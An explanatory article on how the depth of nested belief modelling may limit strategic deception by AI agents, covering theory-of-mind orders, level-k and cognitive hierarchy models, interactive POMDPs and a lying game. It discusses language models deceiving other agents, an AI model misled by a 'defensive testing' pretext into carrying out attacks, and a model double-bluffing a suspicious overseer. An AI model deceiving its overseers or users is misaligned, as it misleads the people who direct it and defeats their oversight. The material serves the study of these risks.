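# How the depth of recursive belief modelling bounds an AI agent's capacity for strategic deception

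## Nested beliefs, strategic deception and the claim that one limits the other

Strategic deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief in order to further the deceiver's goal. To do this, an agent needs some idea of what its target believes, and perhaps also of what the target believes about the deceiver. People and AI systems differ in how many levels of nested belief they can track, and every real agent has a limit. Researchers in game theory, psychology and computer science have asked whether this limit also restricts the deceptions an agent can carry out.

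An old joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow illustrates the steps in nested belief. Suppose Pavel is going to Pinsk and wants to hide it from Trofim. If Trofim trusts him, Pavel can say he is going to Minsk. If Trofim expects a bluff, that answer gives Pavel away, but he can tell the truth and let Trofim conclude that he is going to Minsk. In the joke itself, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) reports as reputedly Freud's favourite, Trofim reasons one step further. He knows that Pavel is going to Pinsk, and calls him a liar for saying "Pinsk" to make him believe that Pavel is going to Minsk.

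Each move requires a thought with more mental states nested inside it. To bluff, Pavel has to think that Trofim will believe something. To double bluff, he has to think that Trofim will think that Pavel is trying to make Trofim believe something. That thought contains three mental states, one inside another, and Trofim's retort requires four. A nested belief is a belief about someone's mental state, which may itself be about another mental state. Wants and intentions count as layers too.

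### Theory of mind, belief order and depth

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to use these to predict what they will do. The standard check for it is the false-belief test, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. As Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe it in *Understanding Large Language Models*, a child watches a character put an object in one place and leave, then sees the object move to another place. The child says where the character will look on returning. To point to the old place rather than just report where the object is now, the child must keep track of what the character believes. In the best-known version, the characters are Sally and Anne. A harder, second-order version asks what one character thinks another believes.

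De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, describe higher-order theory of mind as considering what others believe about one's own beliefs. Pavel has to do this when Trofim is suspicious.

Belief order is the number of belief layers in a statement or question. "Ann thinks Ben thinks the cake is gone" is second-order. Depth describes how an agent models others. An agent of depth 0 does not model others as agents and treats what they do as part of its surroundings. An agent of depth *k* models others as having depth less than *k*. On the train, Trofim needs only depth 0 to take Pavel's word as he would take a timetable. Pavel needs depth 1 to lie to him. Trofim needs depth 2 to suspect a lie, Pavel needs depth 3 for the double bluff, and Trofim needs depth 4 to reason as he does in the joke.

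Several research communities number the same levels of recursive reasoning differently. Level-*k* models, from behavioural game theory, put a player who does not reason about others at level 0 and have each higher level best-respond to the level just below. Work on interactive POMDPs, formal models in which an agent is uncertain about other agents' minds as well as about the world, counts depth of mentalising (DoM) from −1. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which a DoM(−1) agent merely reacts, a DoM(0) agent models others as DoM(−1), and a DoM(1) agent models others as DoM(0) and can reason about how their beliefs will change. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) counts "order of intentionality", the number of mental states in a piece of reasoning, including the reasoner's own.

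The Sally-Anne test therefore gets a different number on each of three scales. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) places it at DoM(0), while counting layers of belief makes it first-order and counting levels of intentionality makes it second-order. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) treats depth of recursion, higher-order theory of mind and depth of mentalising as names for the same thing, which is reasonable as long as one remembers that the scales start from different points.

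| Depth | Whom the agent can model | Level-*k* | DoM | Order of theory of mind | Order of intentionality | Belief layers in a matching question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no one | level 0 | DoM(−1) | zero | 1 | 0: "Where is the cake?" |
| 1 | agents of depth 0 | level 1 | DoM(0) | first | 2 | 1: "Where does Ann think the cake is?" |
| 2 | agents up to depth 1 | level 2 | DoM(1) | second | 3 | 2: "Where does Ann think Ben thinks it is?" |
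| 3 | agents up to depth 2 | level 3 | DoM(2) | third | 4 | 3: the same, with Carol added |
| *k* | agents shallower than *k* | level *k* | DoM(*k*−1) | *k*-th | *k*+1 | *k* |

The questions in the last column follow the pattern of Hi-ToM, a benchmark for language models. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes the benchmark as ranging from a plain question about the world, at order 0, to questions with four layers of nested belief.

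The level-*k* column is the least exact match. Levels count steps of best response in a game, and a player can take one step by predicting an opponent's habit, without attributing any belief to the opponent. *Theory of mind in the Mod game*, which uses an extended form of rock-paper-scissors, therefore matches one step of iterated reasoning to roughly zero-order theory of mind, which would offset the two columns by one row. From here on, "depth" follows the numbering in the first column, with a source's own number in brackets where it differs.

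A question can also take less reasoning to answer than its belief order suggests. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the cake's last move, and all know that the others watched, that one event is enough to answer the question. The paper proposes measuring "effective order" instead. This involves taking the question one layer at a time (Amy's belief, then Amy's belief about Ben's, and so on), finding the latest event in the story that settles each layer, and counting the distinct events. The cake question has a belief order of four but an effective order of one.

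The two measures agree in a smaller story. Ann and Ben see the cake go into the cupboard, then Ben leaves and Ann moves it to the fridge. The question is where Ann thinks Ben thinks the cake is. The move to the fridge determines Ann's own belief, and the earlier move to the cupboard determines her belief about Ben's, so the order is two on both measures. Measuring an agent's depth from its answers requires questions like this one, where the two measures agree.

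An agent may also not use all the depth it is capable of. Wagner and colleagues divide theory of mind into two steps, deciding how deeply to model others and then reasoning correctly at that depth. An agent capable of depth 3 may treat a swindler as an honest stranger because nothing prompted it to reason more deeply. Below, "depth" means the greatest depth an agent can use, since that is what could limit its capacity for deception.

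### What counts as strategic deception

Philosophers traditionally define deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief "that is known or believed to be false" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Computer scientists usually add a motive. In *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent deceives a target when it intentionally leads the target to form or keep a belief that the agent thinks is false, in order to advance its own goal. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) also requires an ulterior goal. Strategic deception here likewise means intentionally causing or sustaining a false belief that serves a goal.

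Deception does not require a lie. Pavel's double bluff, for example, is a true statement. Lying is not enough either, because "deceive" implies success. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but it is only an attempt to deceive.

Causing a false belief by accident does not meet the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks the talk is about C. S. Lewis. Steffi has caused Paul's false belief without intending to.

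Philosophers disagree about whether concealment is deception. Some count it as "negative deception" to stop a person from learning something true. Others answer that this leaves the person ignorant rather than mistaken. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, list omission as one of three mechanisms by which language models deceive, alongside fabrication and misleading framing, but they too tie deception to outputs that induce or maintain false beliefs. The sensible test is whether the concealment induces or maintains a false belief. Hiding a newspaper so that someone never hears of a distant earthquake is only concealment. Keeping quiet so that a colleague goes on believing, falsely, that the chief executive resigned for health reasons is strategic deception if the false belief benefits the person keeping quiet.

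Some behaviour misleads without any intent to mislead. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, only because whining has got it into the garden before. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts this case with a poker player's bluff. The player has a belief about how the opponent will react and would play differently if that belief changed.

A language model's output alone rarely shows whether a false statement is strategic deception. Shi and colleagues give the example "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety." A model might produce this sentence because it lacks better information, because training rewarded agreement with users, or because it has an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief would serve. Only the last would be strategic deception. To call a case strategic, they ask for evidence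 that the model has an objective, that it represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance that objective, and that it chose the output on that basis. Neither this test nor the claims about depth need to settle whether machines have beliefs or intentions in the human sense.

### Three claims about depth

The idea that depth limits deception covers three claims that writers on the subject often run together.

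The *ceiling claim* holds that an agent cannot carry out a deception that requires deeper belief modelling than it is capable of. Sarkadi and colleagues build the lowest level of this claim into their model, in which an agent called Donald tries to deceive one called Ivan. They argue that Donald must have a theory of Ivan's mind, because otherwise he cannot know what Ivan will infer from what he says. If Donald lacks such a theory and Ivan still ends up with a false belief, they do not call it deception. Keller and Eisenmann report a similar argument from Wimmer and Perner, that a deceiver has to treat the other person's false belief as a sub-goal of its own plan. At this level the claim is close to true by definition, since an agent that does not represent anyone's beliefs cannot set out to make them false.

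At greater depths, the ceiling claim could be false, depending on what "needing" means. If a deception needs only the depth that the deceiver used, the claim is true by definition. The claim has content if the depth needed is the number of layers in the explanation of why the trick works on its target. Pavel's double bluff works because of what Trofim thinks Pavel is trying to make him believe, which is three layers. Suppose a Pavel of depth 1 has noticed over many journeys that Trofim always believes the opposite of what he hears. He says "Pinsk" to make Trofim believe "Minsk", and he succeeds. He has deceived Trofim on purpose and for a goal, without knowing why the trick works. If agents like him are common, the ceiling claim fails.

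The *relative-depth claim* holds that an agent can deceive agents that model beliefs less deeply than it does, because they cannot work out what it is doing. On this view, success depends on the difference in depth between the two parties, however deep either of them is. Saad and colleagues describe the deceiver as operating "one ToM order above the target", and say an investigator must then model how the deceiver models the investigator. Alon and colleagues say more starkly that agents with low DoM are "doomed to be manipulated" by those with higher DoM, but add that a shallow agent can still notice that events do not match its expectations and refuse to go on playing.

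The *scaling claim* holds that deceptive capability rises with modelling depth. It describes a trend, so it doesn't establish what any one agent can or cannot do. It is easy to confuse with the ceiling claim. The survey *AI Deception* (2025), for example, lists theory of mind both among the "capability preconditions" of AI deception and among the capabilities that correlate with it. Whether theory of mind is a precondition bears on the ceiling claim, while the correlation bears on the scaling claim. Evidence for either claim is weak evidence for the other.

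Each of the claims can hold while the other two fail:

- **Only the ceiling claim holds.** Suppose that everyone capable of suspicion walks away as soon as anything unexpected happens. An agent that cannot represent a suspicious listener still cannot double-bluff one. But greater depth wins no new victims, because the plain lie to a trusting listener is the only deception that works, and capability is flat from depth 1 upwards.
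- **Only the relative-depth claim holds.** Suppose that habits like Trofim's are so widespread that anyone can learn to deceive anyone. Deeper agents can then deceive shallower ones, who cannot work out how. Shallow agents do just as well against deep ones, so there is neither a ceiling nor an advantage in depth.
- **Only the scaling claim holds.** Suppose that deeper agents succeed more often on average, perhaps because they also plan and talk better. Some shallow agents might still carry off a double bluff by rote, and some shallow targets might still escape by walking away.

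The question now has practical importance for AI because AI agents both deceive and are deceived. Saad and colleagues cite a case in which attackers told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was running defensive tests for a legitimate cybersecurity firm, and it then carried out their attacks. They also cite findings that leading models deceive other agents when this serves an objective. Shi and colleagues write that strategic deception is "bounded only by model capabilities", which leaves open which capability limits it first.

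Depth is an attractive candidate because an examiner can mark the answer to a nested-belief question right or wrong, whereas a successful deception is one the examiner has missed. If the ceiling claim is true, a developer who finds that an agent stops at depth 1 can rule out a double bluff against a suspicious overseer. If the relative-depth claim is true, the developer must measure the overseer's depth as well. The scaling claim would justify more caution with each deeper model, but it would not identify a depth at which an agent is harmless. Only the ceiling claim, then, would let a developer infer from a low score alone that an agent cannot perform a particular deception. The version of Pavel who had learned Trofim's habit is a counterexample to that claim, since he would score depth 1 on the test and still carry out the double bluff.

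## Formal models of agents with limited depth

The reasoning in the train journey could continue past Trofim's retort. Pavel could expect the retort and plan for it, Trofim could expect that, and so on without end. Game theorists first modelled nested belief for players who reason without limit, and models of players with limited depth retain much of that work in reduced form.

### Players with unlimited depth

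Describing such a player directly would take an endless list of beliefs. Let *S* be the set of facts that a player may be unsure of, such as where Pavel is going. A first-order belief gives a probability to each possibility in *S*. A second-order belief gives probabilities to combinations of a fact and a first-order belief of the other player. A third-order belief does the same with the other player's second-order beliefs, and so on.

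In 1967 John Harsanyi represented a player's whole hierarchy of beliefs with a single object, the player's *type*. A type contains all the private information relevant to the player's choice, including the probabilities the player assigns to the facts and to the other player's types. Because those types have beliefs of their own, a short table of probabilities can generate beliefs of every order. Suppose Pavel is either honest or bluffing, and Trofim is either trusting or suspicious. A trusting Trofim is 90% sure that Pavel is honest, and a suspicious one only 30% sure. An honest Pavel thinks it 50% likely that Trofim is trusting, and a bluffing Pavel thinks it 80% likely. A bluffing Pavel therefore assigns an 80% chance to Trofim being 90% sure of his honesty, and a trusting Trofim assigns a 10% chance to facing a Pavel who thinks exactly that. Higher orders follow by repeating the substitution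 with the same four numbers. In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved that, under quite general conditions, some space of types is large enough to contain every coherent hierarchy of beliefs.

The table only works if it is *common knowledge*, which means that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on through every finite level. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example in which even a large number of levels does not do nearly as well as all of them.

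Two players, named Lizzi and Joanna in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, each choose A or B. The world is in state 1 with probability 0.51 and state 2 with probability 0.49. They do best if both choose A in state 1 and both choose B in state 2. Only Lizzi learns the state. In state 2, her computer automatically sends Joanna a message, Joanna's computer confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent. Suppose that each message has a 1% chance of being lost, and that each player gets 2 if both choose the right action and 0 if both choose the wrong one. If they choose differently, the one who chose B loses 4 and the other gains 1.

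If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, the state is 1, and A is better for her whatever Joanna does. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either the state is 1 or Lizzi's first message was lost. The odds are 0.51 to 0.0049, so Joanna is 99% sure of state 1 and also chooses A.

When Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply, Lizzi knows that the state is 2. Either her message was lost or Joanna's reply was, and the first is slightly more likely (50.25%), because a reply can be lost only if the message arrived. If the message was lost, Joanna has sent nothing and chooses A. So B would give Lizzi about −1 on average at best, while A would give her at least 0. She chooses A, although she knows that they should both choose B. The same comparison then holds for Joanna when her computer has sent one message, for Lizzi when hers has sent two, and so on indefinitely.

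At this error rate the exchange averages about a hundred messages, and each one that arrives adds a layer of "she knows that I know". Yet neither player ever chooses B, although both could choose B and collect 2 if state 2 were common knowledge. A deep but finite hierarchy of beliefs is therefore not always a close approximation to an infinite one, and anyone modelling real agents has to specify what a player does when it runs out of levels.

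### Players who stop after *k* steps

The level-*k* model gives the simplest answer, a chain in which each player best-responds to the one a level down:

a(k) = BR(a(k−1))

Here a(k) is the action of a player of depth *k*, and BR stands for best response, the action with the highest expected payoff against a given behaviour. The formula determines every action except a(0), which the modeller must choose.

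The standard illustration of limited depth is a guessing game. Each member of a large group names a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If players of depth 0 guess at random, their average is 50. A player of depth 1 expects that and guesses 33.3. A player of depth 2 expects everyone else to guess 33.3 and so guesses 22.2, and a player of depth 3 guesses 14.8. In general, a player of depth k guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches 0 as k increases. Everyone guessing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of guesses in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Human guesses usually stay well above 0.

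Level-*k* players hold an odd belief, since each is certain that everyone else stops exactly one step earlier. The economists Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong replaced it in their cognitive hierarchy model, where a player allows for every shallower depth at once. The model takes the share of people at each depth from a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts that has a single parameter, the average τ:

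f(k) = e^(−τ) · τ^k / k!

A player of depth *k* knows the true proportions of the shallower players but overlooks everyone at depth *k* or above. The share that this player gives to depth *h* is therefore

g(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1))

With an average depth of 1.5, the two models give these guesses:

| Depth | Level-*k*: expects others to be | Guess | Cognitive hierarchy: expects others to be | Guess |
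|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50 | – | 50 |
| 1 | all depth 0 | 33.3 | all depth 0 | 33.3 |
| 2 | all depth 1 | 22.2 | 40% depth 0, 60% depth 1 | 26.7 |
| 3 | all depth 2 | 14.8 | 28% depth 0, 41% depth 1, 31% depth 2 | 23.9 |
| 4 | all depth 3 | 9.9 | 24% depth 0, 36% depth 1, 27% depth 2, 13% depth 3 | 22.8 |

The level-*k* and cognitive hierarchy models make the same predictions up to depth 1 and differ at greater depths. In the level-*k* model, guesses approach 0 as a player's depth increases, however shallow the other players really are. In the cognitive hierarchy model, they settle at about 22.3, because a very deep player takes almost everyone into account and so has nearly accurate beliefs about the population. Each further level improves those beliefs by less. A level-*k* deceiver therefore prepares for one kind of target and fails if the target is simpler than expected, whereas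 a cognitive-hierarchy deceiver hedges across several kinds.

Limited depth also changes the electronic mail game, where it helps the players coordinate on B. Players who can follow the argument through every level fail to do so. Suppose that a player of depth 0 chooses B as soon as she knows that the state is 2. If Lizzi has depth 1 and her computer has sent one message, she still worries that Joanna received nothing, so she chooses A. Once it has sent two, she knows that Joanna received the first, and she chooses B. Each further step of depth delays the switch to B by at most one message. If both players have depth 3, they both choose B once Lizzi's computer has sent three messages, which happens in 96% of cases when the state is 2.

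In both models, a player's belief about others' depth never changes, which suits a game played once. Over many moves, a player can infer an opponent's depth from its choices. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*, simulated a stag hunt in which two hunters take turns moving along a line of sixteen positions. Either can catch a rabbit alone at position 4, but catching the more valuable stag at position 12 takes both hunters. Hunters of depth 0 (first order, in the paper's count) ignore each other's goals, and each deeper hunter plays the best response to a hunter one level shallower. Pairs of low depth ended up at the rabbit and pairs of greater depth at the stag. Yoshida and colleagues then compared a hunter's moves with those expected at each depth, and could identify the correct depth after about sixty moves.

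However, according to the same paper, hunters with little or no recursive depth will also go for the stag if they care about the other player's payoff. An observer who has not established what a player wants can therefore mistake concern for the other player for deeper recursive reasoning.

### Interactive POMDPs

An agent that deceives someone over a long exchange has to estimate the target's depth and track what the target currently believes, while acting repeatedly and seeing only part of the situation. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) sets out the interactive POMDP, which covers all of this.

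It extends the POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the usual model of one agent acting under uncertainty. The agent cannot see the true state *s* of the world, so it keeps a belief b(s), a probability for each state. After taking action *a* and observing *o*, it revises the belief:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

T is the chance that the action turns state *s* into s′, and O is the chance of the observation in s′. The sum runs over all old states, and ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to 1.

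In the standard example, Ann stands before two doors. One hides a prize worth 10 points and the other hides a tiger, and she loses 100 points if she opens the tiger's door. She can also listen, which uses up 1 point, and she hears correctly which side the growl comes from 85% of the time. If she starts with even odds, one growl on the left makes her 85% sure the tiger is there, and a second makes her 97% sure. On her last move, opening the other door is worth the risk only if she is more than 90% sure, so she needs to hear both growls.

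Now suppose Ben joins Ann, listens for the tiger himself, and has the same choices. Whenever either of them opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. Ann can hear a door creak when Ben opens it, with 90% accuracy. At depth 0, she treats Ben as noise in the environment. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's version, she assumes that each door opens by itself with probability 0.1 at every turn, and she doesn't revise this assumption in response to Ben's actions.

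**The interactive state.** An Ann of greater depth puts Ben into her picture of the world. Each possibility she considers is now a pair, consisting of a state of the world and a type of Ben, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call this pair an interactive state. As in Harsanyi's games, Ben's type contains his current beliefs. It also contains the parts of him that stay the same during play, namely what he wants, what he can do and how well he hears. Alon and colleagues call this fixed part his persona. An Ann of depth 1 considers only Bens of depth 0, who have beliefs about the tiger but none about her mind. An Ann of depth 2 considers Bens of depth 1, whose beliefs cover both the tiger and an Ann of depth 0. (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's levels match the depths used here.)

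The framework's rules prevent Ann from directly observing or changing Ben's beliefs. She can influence them only by doing something that he will notice and interpret for himself, so deception always works through the target's own reasoning.

**The update at depth 1.** Suppose that Ann knows Ben's persona and is unsure only of his belief b₀ about the tiger. Write *a* and *o* for Ann's action and observation, *c* and *q* for Ben's, and Q for the chance that Ben observes *q*. Her new belief is

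b₁′(s′, b₀′) ∝ Σ b₁(s, b₀) · P(c | b₀) · T(s′ | s, a, c) · O(o | s′, a, c) · Q(q | s′, a, c)

The sum runs over every old state *s*, old belief b₀, action *c* and observation *q* that would leave Ben believing b₀′. Ann starts from each pair of state and belief she thought possible and works out what Ben would do if he held that belief. She then works out where the tiger would be, how well that fits what she heard, and what Ben might have heard. Finally, she applies the ordinary POMDP update to Ben's old belief to get his new one.

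Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi work through one such update with numbers. Ann has no idea where the tiger is, and she knows that Ben has none either. She can predict that he will listen, since an agent with even odds would not open a door. After he has listened, he will be either 85% or 15% sure that the tiger is on the left. Before she listens herself, Ann gives 0.425 to the tiger being on the left with Ben leaning left, and 0.075 to the tiger being on the left with Ben misled. The two cases with the tiger on the right have the same probabilities. Then she hears a growl on the left and no creak. The first case rises to 0.72 and the second to 0.13, so she is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. Adding up the cases in which Ben leans left gives 0.745, so Ann can estimate what Ben believes although he has not told her anything.

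**The update at depth 2.** An Ann of depth 2 uses the same formula with a richer Ben in it:

b₂′(s′, b₁′) ∝ Σ b₂(s, b₁) · P(c | b₁) · T(s′ | s, a, c) · O(o | s′, a, c) · Q(q | s′, a, c)

This time the sum runs over the cases that would leave Ben with the belief b₁′ about the tiger *and about Ann*. To find those cases, Ann must run the whole depth-1 update as Ben would, once for each thing he might have heard, and that update includes Ben's simulation of Ann's depth-0 update. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) gives the example of an agent who finds two versions of Ben equally likely. One has no idea what she believes about the tiger, and the other thinks she probably knows where it is.

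Alon and colleagues, who are interested in deception rather than tigers, remove the hidden world. Their players see each other's moves, and the only unknown is what kind of player the other one is. The updates become short enough to compare at a glance. With ψ for Ben's persona, an Ann of depth 1 [DoM(0)] uses

b₁′(ψ) ∝ P(c | ψ, a) · b₁(ψ)

which is ordinary detective work: how likely was that move from someone like this? An Ann of depth 2 [DoM(1)] uses

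b₂′(ψ, b₁′) ∝ P(c | ψ, b₁, a) · b₂(ψ, b₁)

where b₁′ is what Ben's belief b₁ turns into once he has seen her move *a*. At depth 1, Ann's own move matters only because Ben may react to it. At depth 2, it also changes what he thinks of her, and she can work out by how much.

**Planning.** To choose an action, Ann looks ahead. For each type of Ben that she considers possible, she solves his decision problem and so predicts his next move. She weights the predictions by her belief and picks the action with the best total of present and future reward:

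U(b) = max over *a* of { R(b, a) + γ · Σ P(o | a, b) · U(b′) }

R is the reward she expects now, b′ is her belief after observing *o*, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a three-move tiger game, an Ann of depth 1 who began with no information about Ben's beliefs can assign probability 0.966, after one growl, to Ben listening again. An Ann of depth 0 can only assign it 0.8. With only one move to play, the two do equally well, because there is no later move that a better forecast could improve.

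Alon and colleagues split the benefit of an action into its immediate payoff and the later benefit it brings by changing the other player's belief, and therefore that player's behaviour. A planner of depth 2 or more includes this later benefit in its calculations, so it may accept a loss now to create a belief that benefits it later. It doesn't have to be programmed to deceive, because maximising U will produce a false belief in the other player if that is worth more to the planner than a true one.

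### The cost of each added level

Most of Ann's computation goes into solving Ben's decision problem. Suppose that she considers ten possible Bens. At depth 1 she solves ten problems before turning to her own. At depth 2 each of those Bens considers ten possible Anns, which makes a hundred problems, and at depth 3 there are a thousand. With *M* candidates at each level, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi estimate that reasoning at depth *l* takes as much work as solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. Solving even one POMDP is PSPACE-hard over a limited number of moves, which in practice means that nobody expects a fast method that works in every case. Over endless play, no algorithm can solve POMDPs in general.

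Assuming only ten candidates also understates the problem. Ben's belief about the tiger can be any number between 0 and 1, so Ann's depth-1 belief is a curve over that range for each door. Her depth-2 belief is a distribution over all the curves that could describe Ben's depth-1 belief, and curves of arbitrary shape have no finite description. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz prove that beliefs from depth 2 upwards cannot be computed in full generality, so any working program has to restrict which beliefs it represents.

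Their remedy is to replace the full distribution with a sample. Ann keeps *N* guesses, called particles, each consisting of a position for the tiger and one possible model of Ben. For every particle, she works out Ben's move, draws the tiger's next position at random, and updates Ben's belief for each thing he might have heard. If Ben has particles of his own, she updates his belief by running the same procedure one level down. She then weights the resulting particles by how well they fit her own observation and draws a new set of *N* from them, so particles that fit poorly tend to be replaced by copies of those that fit well.

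With 500 particles, one belief update in the tiger game took 0.148 seconds at depth 1, compared with almost 22 seconds for a method that covered the range of beliefs with a regular grid. At depth 2, the particle method took 2 minutes 23 seconds and the grid nearly 35 minutes. These times were measured on a Pentium IV and would be shorter on current hardware, but the ratio between depths matters more. Adding one level made the particle method almost a thousand times slower. Doubling the number of particles roughly doubled the time at depth 1 and multiplied it by five at depth 2. Sampling replaces an enormous *M* with a manageable *N* but leaves the exponent unchanged, so at depth 3, 500 particles per level would require solving up to 125 million models. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz also trim the planning step by looking ahead only to observations that are likely to occur, but they still call deep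 nesting intractable.

An agent that could model further levels of belief still has a reason to stop early, because each level takes more thinking. In most formal models the modeller sets the depth in advance, a practice Wagner and colleagues criticize. In *The Theory of Mind Utility*, Gurney and Marsella (2026) let the depth vary with the occasion. Their agent builds a branching tree of who thinks what about whom, and adds a level only while the expected gain in confidence outweighs the extra thinking required. The agent's own sophistication also limits the whole tree, and its estimate of the other person's sophistication limits how much reasoning it attributes to that person. Gurney and Marsella provide a specification and a demonstration program but have not yet tested the proposal on people.

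### Where the recursion ends

The models differ in how they define the lowest level of the hierarchy, whether players are unsure of each other's depth, and whether players learn as they play.

| Model | Behaviour at depth 0 | Is the player unsure of others' depth? | Do beliefs change during play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-*k* | an action the modeller picks | no, others are exactly one step shallower | no |
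| Cognitive hierarchy | an action the modeller picks | yes, over all shallower depths, in fixed proportions | no |
| Stag hunt of Yoshida and colleagues | pursues its own goal and ignores the other's | yes | yes, about the other's depth |
| Interactive POMDP | plans alone and treats others as noise, or follows a fixed rule | possible, but many versions assume exactly one step shallower | yes, about the world and the other's persona and beliefs |

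The last column matters most for strategic deception. A level-*k* player can outguess an opponent but cannot mislead one, because no player in the model updates their beliefs in response to what others do. A deceiver can build trust over several rounds and then exploit it only if the target learns. Of the four models, only the interactive POMDP has both targets who learn about a deceiver's persona and deceivers who foresee what those targets will learn.

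All four rest on the behaviour assumed at depth 0, which the modeller chooses. A depth-0 player might pick every action equally often, follow a small set of mechanical rules, or tally the opponent's past moves and expect the same frequencies in future. This last method is known as fictitious play, and *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) traces it back to 1951. The recursion doesn't determine which of these assumptions is right, and every higher level depends on the one chosen.

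In the guessing game, a player who guesses 22.2 has depth 2 if depth-0 players average 50, but depth 1 if they average 33.3. In the electronic mail game, players of depth 3 nearly always coordinate on B if depth-0 players choose B once they learn the state. If depth-0 players always choose A, players at every other depth also choose A, because it is their best response.

Which lie works, and how much it earns the deceiver, also depends on how the target thinks a depth-0 player behaves. In the ultimatum-game simulation of Alon and colleagues, the deceiver succeeds by posing as a player who makes random offers, which it can do only because the target's list of possible depth-0 players includes a random one. Alon and colleagues expect deception to occur with other lists too, provided that the target would treat some type on the list better than the deceiver's true type. Two targets of equal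 depth can have different lists, and measuring their depth would not reveal the difference.

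## What each added level of depth gives a deceiver

On D-Day in 1944, the Allies feinted at Calais and attacked Normandy. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) uses this example to ask how a message that takes no effort or resources to send can mislead an enemy. Such a message could not mislead anyone if both sides were fully rational and both knew it. The Germans would gain nothing by trusting an announcement from someone who wanted them to be wrong, so they would ignore it, and the Allies would have no reason to prefer one announcement to another. Crawford makes lying possible by adding players whose strategic reasoning is limited, along with rational players who take advantage of them. A reduced version of the game is small enough to work through one level of depth at a time.

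### The announcement game

A sender announces "left" or "right", then goes to one of the two sides. A receiver hears the announcement and picks a side. The receiver wins a point from the sender if they choose the same side, and loses a point to the sender if they don't. The lecture slides *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* model D-Day as much the same game, except that an undefended Calais is worth 2 to the Allies and an undefended Normandy only 1. When both sides are worth the same, the sender only has to decide whether to tell the truth or lie, and the receiver only has to decide whether to believe the announcement or invert it by picking the other side. The sender wins if the receiver believes a lie or inverts a truth.

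Suppose depth-0 senders are honest, depth-0 receivers are credulous, and every deeper player best-responds to an opponent exactly one level shallower, as in the level-*k* model. At depth 1, the sender expects a credulous receiver and lies, while the receiver expects an honest sender and believes the message. The depth-2 sender expects a depth-1 receiver, who still believes the message, so it lies too. The depth-2 receiver expects a depth-1 sender, who lies, so it inverts the message. Each remaining row follows from the row above in the same way.

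| Depth | The sender expects the receiver to | so the sender | The receiver expects the sender to | so the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | tells the truth | – | believes |
| 1 | believe | lies | tell the truth | believes |
| 2 | believe | lies | lie | inverts |
| 3 | invert | tells the truth | lie | inverts |
| 4 | invert | tells the truth | tell the truth | believes |
| 5 | believe | lies | tell the truth | believes |

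After depth 3 the pattern repeats. A sender's behaviour changes only at every second level. For example, the depth-2 sender tells the same lie as the depth-1 sender, though its reasoning is more elaborate.

A sender one level deeper than the receiver always wins, because that is the receiver it has prepared for. With a lead of two levels, the sender wins only half of the pairings in the table. A depth-2 sender beats a depth-0 receiver, but a depth-3 sender loses to a depth-1 receiver because the sender tells the truth and the receiver believes it. With a lead of three levels, the sender always loses, because it has prepared for a receiver two levels deeper than the real one, and receivers two levels apart always do opposite things. The same pattern holds when the receiver is deeper than the sender. The deeper player wins eighteen of the thirty pairings of unequal depth in the table, which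 is not much better than chance. The relative-depth claim therefore needs qualifying, at least for players this sure of their opponent's depth, because a lead of one level is enough to win and a lead of several levels can be worse than no lead.

The depth-3 sender tells the truth in order to deceive, as Pavel does in his double bluff, while the depth-0 sender tells it out of honesty. Both mislead a depth-2 receiver. Someone who checked only whether announcements were true could not tell the two senders apart.

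### Uncertainty about the target's depth

The depth-3 sender loses to a depth-1 receiver because it is certain that its receiver has depth 2. Suppose it instead has cognitive-hierarchy beliefs with an average depth of 1.5, the value used in the guessing game and estimated for people by Camerer, Ho and Chong. It then expects about 31% of receivers to have depth 2 and invert the message, because they think most senders are depth-1 liars. It expects the other 69% to have depth 0 or 1 and believe the message. The sender therefore lies, expecting to gain 0.38 points on average, whereas it would expect to lose as much by telling the truth.

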